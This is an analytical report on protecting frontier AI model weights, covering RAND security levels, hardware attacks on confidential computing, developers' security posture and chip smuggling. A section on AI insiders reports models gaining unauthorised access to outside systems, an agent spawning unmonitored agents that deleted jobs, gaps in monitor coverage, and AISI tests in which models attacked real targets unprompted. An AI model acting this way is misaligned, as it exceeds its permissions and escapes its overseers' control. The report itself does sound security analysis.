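RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The fixed software would hinder a developer that improves its products every week, and it could delay fixes for newly discovered flaws. All training would have to take place elsewhere, so the weights would need equally good protection before they reached the site.

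RAND says that such sites can be built today with proven technology, although it wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. The statements are easier to reconcile because the 2024 report covered a model's whole life, including public use, while the new design handles one narrow task and gives up much of the convenience. The individual technologies may be proven, but the combined design is still only a plan, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

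### Open questions and missing tests

The SL5 draft lists open questions, several of which could change its main requirements. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to exclude spies. Companies lack access to many government records, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. Another is how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, which matters because the industry recruits worldwide. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

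The draft calls for AI chips that protect weights even from the host computer and from people who physically open the chips. Chip makers must design in these features early, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will exist when developers need them.

Other open questions concern how strict the rules should be, including whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding it requires, and whether commercial encryption devices are good enough. Better devices exist, but only governments and their contractors can get the ones the NSA certifies for this purpose.

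Another problem is that the draft lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify its buildings as secure. The authors question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A security chief who refuses to certify a finished building could delay a model worth billions of dollars to the company, so the chief has a strong incentive to approve the building.

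Nobody has publicly shown that any of these designs can withstand a real attack by a state. The RAND benchmarks and the SL5 draft rest largely on the judgement of experts, many of whom disagree about what the highest levels require. Developers can gather some evidence by hiring people to attack their systems. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for repeated attempts to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools, and the SL5 draft builds on a NIST control that requires tests of whether data can escape.

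A test attack can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence of safety because the hired attackers have less time and money than a state and have to obey the law. A company could not fully imitate an OC5 operation, so confidence in SL5 will have to come partly from proofs, inspections and what intelligence agencies are willing to disclose about how they would attack such a site.

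## Can chips keep a model secret from whoever runs the machine?

A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. While they are decrypted, anyone who controls the computer can normally copy them. This is a particular problem when a developer rents its computers from a cloud company, but it also matters when an intruder has taken over a machine the developer owns.

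Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. A processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and shuts out the rest of the machine. Even administrators with full control of the operating system should see only encrypted data. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security.

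### From a key in the chip to a readable model

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a cloud company's data centre without letting the company read the weights. This takes five steps, and the developer has to trust somebody at each one.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a signing key from this number, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the processor's signatures. Anyone who has the secret can sign false statements that appear to come from the chip, so the developer has to trust the manufacturer not to leak it and to have designed a chip that never reveals it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors.

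When the cloud company starts the protected area, the processor's firmware takes a cryptographic fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software that goes into it. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint, so the developer does not have to trust the cloud company at this step, though it does have to trust the firmware.

The processor then signs the measurement to produce an attestation. An AI server needs two attestations, because the AI chip is a separate device from the central processor (CPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an attestation from an Nvidia AI chip with one from TDX, the protected environment on Intel's server processors. An attestation shows which software started but not whether it has flaws, so the developer must also trust the people who wrote and checked that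 software.

Next, a service run by the developer compares the attestations with a list of approved software and hardware. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights. The developer has to trust the service's staff and its connection to the attested machine. That connection may be vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to its connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

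Finally, software in the protected area decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted link. The developer has to trust the hardware to keep other programs out of the protected area, and trust its own software not to send the weights out with the model's answers.

Confidential computing is attractive mainly because the cloud company is not on this list of trusted parties. But the makers of both chips are, and a government might be able to pressure them.

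### What current AI chips offer

Nvidia made confidential computing generally available on its H100 chips in June 2024 and later extended it to newer chips, including Blackwell, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The early versions suited small models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested Google Cloud's version, which gives each rented machine one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding 2 terabytes of model weights would take at least 25 of these chips.

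A customer who wanted to protect several connected H100s had to take all the chips in a server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that Blackwell's B300 servers can divide their chips among customers in sets of one, two, four or eight. The cloud company still runs the switches that connect the chips, so it could interrupt a customer's work, as it could by cutting the power. Confidential computing is meant only to keep data secret and unaltered, so it doesn't prevent such interruptions.

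The protection also slows work down somewhat. On H100-generation chips, tasks that were mostly calculation ran almost as fast as usual, but tasks that moved a lot of data between the CPU and the AI chip slowed down more.

The draft SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues would require each AI chip to have its own identity and attestation. Each chip would also have to control access to its own memory, encrypt its links to other chips, resist physical tampering and run only authorised code. Blackwell falls short because it relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may defeat the AI chip's too. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which set out the attacks a product is meant to resist.

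An attacker might also extract the weights using only authorised code, by combining permitted operations that are each harmless on their own. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, counters this by having the AI chip's firmware attest to the sequence of tasks. It also removes the need for the model's owner to trust the CPU. Alternatively, a developer could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks weights. This needs no help from the chip maker but may make the software harder to build.

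AI developers are preparing to use confidential computing for their public services. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working on this with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Most efforts concern inference, although training servers hold equally sensitive material. There is also no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers' chips.

### Four attacks on encrypted memory

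Manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack partly to make confidential computing fast enough for large workloads. Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, whereas its server design protects up to a terabyte. To protect that much memory, Intel adopted encryption that always turns the same data into the same scrambled text, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail*. The server design also dropped protection against replay, in which an attacker feeds old data back to the processor.

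Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Some interposers only record the encrypted traffic, in which repeated patterns can reveal secrets. Others interfere with it so that the processor uses the wrong data.

| Attack | What the researchers showed | Equipment cost | Access needed | Manufacturers' replies |
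|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Read secrets protected by Intel SGX, a protected environment for single programs | Up to $1,000 | Direct access to the server | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX; also broke AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Direct access to install the board | Intel: outside the protection it offers; an optional setting helps |
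| TEE.fail (2025) | Stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; passed Nvidia's check with unprotected work | Under $1,000 | Direct access, plus control of the system software | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged the issue |
| DDRop (2026) | Took control of machines protected by Intel TDX and forged attestations; more limited effect on AMD | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the system software | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

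WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, says their device cost less than 50 euros. Specialists already knew about the weakness behind WireTap, but exploiting it became drastically cheaper, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*.

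Battering RAM also showed the limits of checking a server only when it starts. The same researchers had earlier broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM gets past the start-up check for such attacks because its board works normally during the check and starts interfering only afterwards.

TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in current servers. It is more serious for AI because the attack worked without breaking Nvidia's chip. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation with a stolen key and presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. They could then run AI work with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

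An attacker can use the stolen key to sign false attestations for any machine, so they need not tamper with the server that holds the model. They could take a signing key from a poorly guarded server elsewhere, pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and ask the developer's key service for the key that decrypts the weights. A developer can reduce this danger by accepting only a list of known processors in buildings it trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of blockchain systems are adopting such lists or checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility.

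DDRop, published in September 2026, is harder to notice than TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory down. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It silently stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using the old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack replayed old data undetected on a fully updated TDX system, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* assumes that the hardware detects replay.

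TDX has an optional, stronger setting that stops DDRop from reading another customer's memory, but it does not stop an attacker from forging the attestation of a machine they started themselves. The forgery may be just as bad for a model's owner, because the key service would send the decryption key to a machine with a back door.

### Why the manufacturers have not fixed the flaw

The manufacturers do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel said after WireTap and Battering RAM, and again after TEE.fail, that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. AMD planned no countermeasures to TEE.fail for the same reason, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

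These weaknesses would be difficult to repair. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update (a correction to a chip's built-in instructions). The DDRop researchers say a simple software patch is not feasible for their attack either, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A lasting repair probably requires new chips that can check whether data is current across a terabyte of memory without becoming too slow.

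Intel sensibly advises customers to find out who physically protects the machines they rely on. But this undermines the main selling point of confidential computing, which is that customers don't have to trust the cloud company, because they still have to trust it to guard its servers.

The cost of the equipment no longer protects anyone. Researchers once estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, roughly a thousand times the $159 that DDRop's parts cost. All four devices fit within the $1,000 budget that RAND allows for an amateur's operation. The $159 excludes research and assembly, but the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so others can avoid much of the research. Attackers still need access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several possible attackers, including data-centre staff and contractors, people who handle hardware during delivery, and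 governments that compel access.

### Attacks by a cloud host that need only software

A malicious cloud company may be able to break a chip's protections without opening the server. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that uses only software the host controls. It let them read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestations, with a 100 per cent success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

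SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious host, so AMD treated this attack as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors. But in September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which achieves similar results by corrupting the routing of data inside the same part of the processor.

Attestation reports the firmware version, so customers should be able to check whether the host has installed AMD's updates. The attack on EPYC Milan undermines this check for that generation, because someone with the chip's secret can report a version that is not installed.

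Fabricked and Mior show a more direct failure of confidential computing than the interposer attacks do, because AMD had promised to stop this kind of attacker. The flaws they exploit are also easier to fix. A customer who insists on current firmware is protected against known attacks of this kind, but probably not against new ones.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues warn that even the best current system depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. They describe a proposed replacement, the secure weight module, which is a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does every calculation that uses them. The device would take in prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

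A secure weight module resembles the hardware security modules in which organisations already keep encryption keys, but it would need a powerful AI accelerator inside its sealed case, whereas existing modules contain fairly simple chips. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions for an attacker to misuse. It would keep the weights in memory that accepts them only once, separate from the memory for prompts and answers. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything invalid. If somebody tried to open the case, the module would detect this and erase its secrets.

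The module would protect better than current AI chips against a skilled attacker who has the hardware in a laboratory. It might also be simple enough to make formal verification of its main security features practical. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should lose less than 10 per cent of its speed to remain useful.

Nobody has yet built a complete module. The existing US standard for tamper-resistant devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, which counted from 2026 means about 2028 to 2030. The full module is probably several years from production, so it may arrive too late for developers who want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

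AMD has announced commercial Versal chips with a similar kind of tamper protection. A layer of sensors is bonded to the back of the chip, where an attacker could otherwise observe the circuits or disturb them with a laser, and the chip will not start if someone removes the layer. AMD intends these chips for defence, finance, networking and industrial equipment, not as the main processors for large AI models. It does not expect samples until the second half of 2027, and it cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

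A sealed module would still have to give answers, and a rival could use them for distillation. The module's designers could withhold the model's reasoning, add a little random noise to the answers, or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. But Gekker and colleagues point out that no body of research shows how to make AI inference safe against extraction, whereas devices that store keys are based on decades of cryptographic research.

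The module would also leave other copies of the weights exposed, because the proposal focuses on inference. Developers would still train their models on ordinary AI chips and would have to protect those systems separately. A person or company must also control the keys for loading weights and updating the device, and would become an obvious target.

### Which attackers each option stops

| Protection | Remote intruder | Cloud operator | State that holds the machine |
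|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage alone | Little help once the intruder controls a running machine | Little help while the model runs | Protects machines seized while switched off |
| Confidential computing on current chips | Substantial help | Helps against administrators who use only software | Little more than encrypted storage |
| The same, with listed chips in a well-guarded building | Substantial help | Also makes physical tampering much harder | Little help once the state controls the building |
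| Secure weight module, if it works as intended | Strong help | Strong help | Possible, but unproven |

Confidential computing is most useful against a remote intruder. Someone who takes over the host's operating system finds encrypted memory instead of readable weights, and cannot install an interposer remotely. The intruder could still exploit a flaw in the approved software or look for an unprotected copy elsewhere. An intruder with an accomplice in the data centre could also use DDRop.

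"Cloud operator" can mean one employee or the whole company. The chip's protections hinder an administrator who works only through software, provided that the company has installed the latest fixes. A technician who can open the server needs cheap parts, some skill and a few minutes unobserved to defeat them. Guards, cameras and a rule against working alone would make this harder, but the company controls all three. A developer that doubts the company's honesty therefore needs its own staff on site or its own building.

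A state that holds the machine has plenty of time and no guards to avoid. If it seized the servers while they were switched off, it would get only encrypted weights, and the developer could refuse to release the key. This safeguard works only if the developer knows about the seizure. A state that took over a data centre secretly could keep the servers running, install interposers and continue to receive keys.

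Even a good secure weight module might eventually be opened. Suppose a state seizes 1,000 modules, each with a full copy of the weights, and each attempt to open one has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 99 per cent chance of opening at least one and getting the weights. If the model is instead so large that its owner splits it into 25 parts, with each part stored on 40 of the modules, the chance of recovering every part is practically zero.

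But the attempts would not be independent. If engineers learned a reliable way to open one module, they could probably open the rest, and splitting the model would only give them more work. A module meant for use in a hostile country would therefore have to withstand people who had already practised on many others of the same design.

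## How well protected are leading developers, and is the threat growing?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal (2026).

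The rating is vague. Reuters does not name the assessors or list the missing controls. A company "just below SL3" could lack one of the 262 controls in RAND's framework, or fifty.

As reported, neither company disputed the rating. OpenAI said that model security was a main priority and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Proto Thema. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, ynet reports. If Anthropic leads Chinese developers by the average of seven months, a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of that lead. That is a large sacrifice, but its size doesn't show how much harder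 the weights have become to steal.

### Anthropic's account of its own limits

Anthropic had already described the limits of its security in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The company protects its models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard from its own policy that differs from RAND's SL3. According to rud.is' commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes attacks by sophisticated insiders and by states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

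Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of them suggests that its security falls somewhat short of that level. This supports Rosen's judgement, and Anthropic has little reason to make its security sound worse than it is.

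Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access weights, a block on all programs not specifically approved, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Many of the controls resemble RAND's recommendations. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the data limit covers every copy of the weights. The redactions are reasonable, since revealing weaknesses would help a thief, but they make the published list poor evidence of how well the controls work.

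When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it aimed the protections for model weights at non-state attackers. Fifteen months later, the protections were still aimed at much the same attackers, although the models had become more capable and more valuable to steal.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than its own defences. It also argues that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft more attractive, because they close off easier ways to get a model's abilities. This last effect is probably limited to attackers who are able to steal weights, and is unlikely to apply to a small company that can no longer distil Claude.

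Suppliers have already caused one breach. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key let them use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but did not give them its weights. Anthropic learned of the breach only through an outside tip in April 2026, and contained it within 90 minutes.

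### Promises, self-assessments and audits

Other developers have also published documents that mention weight security, but a promise about future models is weaker evidence of protection than an assessment of current defences.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends protection ranging from RAND's SL2 for models with certain dangerous skills to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These targets do not show what level Google has reached. In its Frontier AI Framework of the same month, Meta promises to restrict access to a model that crosses its highest risk threshold to a small number of experts. It also promises to protect such a model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which allows it to reject measures that cost too much. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI says it considers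 its current security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker.

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so nobody needs to steal them. A developer that publishes weights still has unreleased models and know-how to protect.

| Developer | Public position | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects against criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attacks | Self-assessment, August 2026 |
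| OpenAI | Uses several layers of protection, including AI tools | Statement to the press, December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | Target, February 2025 |
| Meta | Would restrict and protect a model above its highest risk threshold | Conditional promise, February 2025 |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated non-state attacker | Self-assessment, August 2025 |
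| DeepSeek | Published R1's weights | Not applicable to R1 |

The documents from 2025 may no longer describe what those companies do. The statements also can't be used to rank the companies' security. Anthropic has admitted more weaknesses than xAI, which makes it look worse, but it has also disclosed more.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the second category includes SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic is therefore recommending a higher level than it has reached itself. It may fear losing ground to rivals if it alone pays for SL4, but its models stay at the lower level until a rule binds every developer.

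No developer appears to have published an outside audit of its weight security. The assessments behind the Financial Times report may include one, but they are not public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a procedure for external review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested a review of the August report but did not. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that assessors also lack an agreed way to do the work.

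### Slow progress since 2024

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. Three months later, RAND listed seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access to them and programmes against insider threats. None was widely used, and RAND thought companies could adopt all of them within a year.

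If the 2026 ratings are right, two of the richest developers had still not clearly passed SL3 after two and a half years. They have made progress, though. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. RAND's levels are also broad, so a company can improve a great deal within one. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because Ladish was guessing from outside before RAND had published its full benchmarks.

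### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models, so no weights were stolen.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

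Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not caused it and disputed his description of the company's security.

OpenAI believed the hacker was one person without a state's resources. If so, such a person could read technical discussions at a leading developer. But OpenAI may have been wrong, and it did not share the case with the investigators best placed to check. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, and only through a newspaper, so the small number of known breaches at AI developers is weak evidence that breaches are rare.

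### Are attackers gaining?

AI can replace some of the skilled people who distinguish RAND's higher classes of attacker from its lower ones. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described malicious cyber operations that had used its models since December 2025, and concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic found no such activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic caught these cases and chose to describe them, so they show what some attackers can do but not how many do it.

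RAND's scores give a rough measure of that gap, with two attacks likely to succeed at OC2 and 13 at OC3. AI would not enable a lone professional to carry out all 13, since some require money for bribes or a job at the company. It would help most with attacks that consist of writing and running code, such as those through third-party code in the target's software, which RAND scores at 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3.

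Security levels are defined by the attackers they stop, so a developer can drop a level when attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. A company that can barely keep out a criminal gang today will no longer manage it if AI gives that gang some of the skills of an intelligence agency.

AI has made the biggest visible difference in finding software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software during tests. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Mythos Preview then found thousands, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nevo guessed in 2024 that China held "dozens or hundreds" of secret flaws, but these counts are not equivalent. A state keeps flaws that it can use in an attack, and many of those an AI model finds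 may be useless for that.

Some researchers doubt that the newest models make much difference, because smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download may already do much of what Mythos does, according to Fortune. The security firm AISLE reached this view after studying several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. If AISLE is right, withholding the best models from the public delays attackers less than the models' developers hope.

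The overall threat may also have changed less than the number of discovered flaws suggests. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models able to do severe damage in cyberspace were "months away". CyberScoop contrasts this warning with a recent report that the threat level across the internet had not materially changed. But in a working draft from July, the internet-security specialist Eric Rescorla judges that the present situation favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time (Rescorla 2026).

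Both views could be correct. Most criminals attack the easiest targets, and they may already have had enough known flaws to exploit before AI found more. A frontier developer has to worry about the few attackers who specifically want its models, and an average for the whole internet reveals little about those attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In ten runs, or about 8 per cent, a model acted against real targets on the internet without human direction. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to rud.is.

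The tests show that a model can choose a target and begin an attack that nobody asked for. The 8 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often customers' models do this, because the testers had given the models internet access and switched off their usual safeguards. It also counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The results do not show whether a model could get through the defences of a company at SL3.

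### The warning about encryption

The Financial Times report came two days after the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to encryption. It urged agencies with national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. It advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

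In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, the NSA said that progress in AI did not yet endanger encryption in an "immediate and widespread" way. The agencies did not specify the discoveries. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, but the accounts from Reuters and CBS News do not support this. Anthropic did announce a method that a quantum computer could use against post-quantum encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, considers such threats largely hypothetical for now.

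The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. This threatens model weights less than diplomatic secrets, because a spy who recorded a transfer of weights today and decrypted it in five years would get a model that newer ones had long surpassed.

Forged digital signatures would be a more urgent problem for AI developers. Chips sign attestations and software makers sign updates, so an attacker who could forge those signatures could immediately pass off a compromised machine or program as genuine. None of the official statements claims that anyone can do this.

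The warning gives spies another reason to break into AI companies. CBS News notes that thieves could steal any code-breaking methods the developers discover. Limits on outgoing data would do almost nothing to stop such a theft, because a code-breaking method can be very short.

### When the insider is an AI system

Developers have to treat their own models as possible insider threats. An AI agent inside a developer's network has permissions, works with sensitive code and may run for hours unsupervised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and OpenAI's models have also reached systems they were not supposed to.

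Anthropic uses AI models to review records of what its agents have done, and researchers examine about 50 suspicious cases a week. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common types of agent, but another checks only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. If an agent misbehaved 100 times in that traffic, the monitor would have only an 18 per cent chance of sampling any of it. Because the monitors review actions only after they happen, they can help to identify who carried out a theft but cannot prevent it.

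In one case at Anthropic, an employee's agent started other agents that the company was not monitoring, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out from the damage after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

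AI insiders also weaken some defences designed for people, such as the rule that two people must approve access. Two copies of one model may share a fault or respond to the same trick, so approval by a second copy adds much less protection than approval by a second person. At least one approver should be a person or, failing that, a very different system.

Anthropic thinks it would probably detect a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from doing so. He points out that Anthropic found its three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests. Anthropic argues that present models lack the ability to hide a long theft, and it may be right. But this argument relies on the models' limitations rather than the company's security measures, so it weakens as models become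 more capable.

### What the same tools offer defenders

The skills that help a model exploit software flaws also help it repair them. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. This gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers could use the same model.

A frontier developer is unusually well placed to benefit from using AI in its own defence. It can search its code for flaws before the code goes into use, with a model that no outsider has. It can also have models read far more activity records than its security staff could. A state's stock of secret software flaws would also lose value if defenders found and fixed the same ones. A typical secret flaw has stayed undiscovered for five years, and routine AI searches could shorten that considerably.

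After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to update systems that serve customers. That may be too slow if an attacker can use a model to work out the original flaw from a published repair within hours. AI also does little to protect against a bribed employee, a tampered chip or a forgotten copy of the weights.

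The developer's advantage depends on keeping its best model to itself. Anyone who stole the weights could use the same model to search the developer's software for flaws, and could remove the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests.

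## Can chips enforce export rules, and can those features be secured?

Smugglers have moved large numbers of export-controlled chips into China, and the US government usually finds out only if somebody investigates. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export.

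Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or on a chip that report on or limit its use, could fill this gap. The mildest would confirm roughly where a chip is. The strictest would stop a chip from working unless an authority had approved what its owner wanted to do. Stricter mechanisms give owners more reason to break a chip's defences and need technology that is further from being ready.

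### The scale of chip smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

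Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales per seller. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows how good that analogy is.

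The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so its similar result is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be.

Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, in which the publicly alleged cases alone amount to about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

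The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged three people who had worked for the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales and sent more than $510 million of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with Supermicro labels while the real ones were on their way to China. One defendant, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty.

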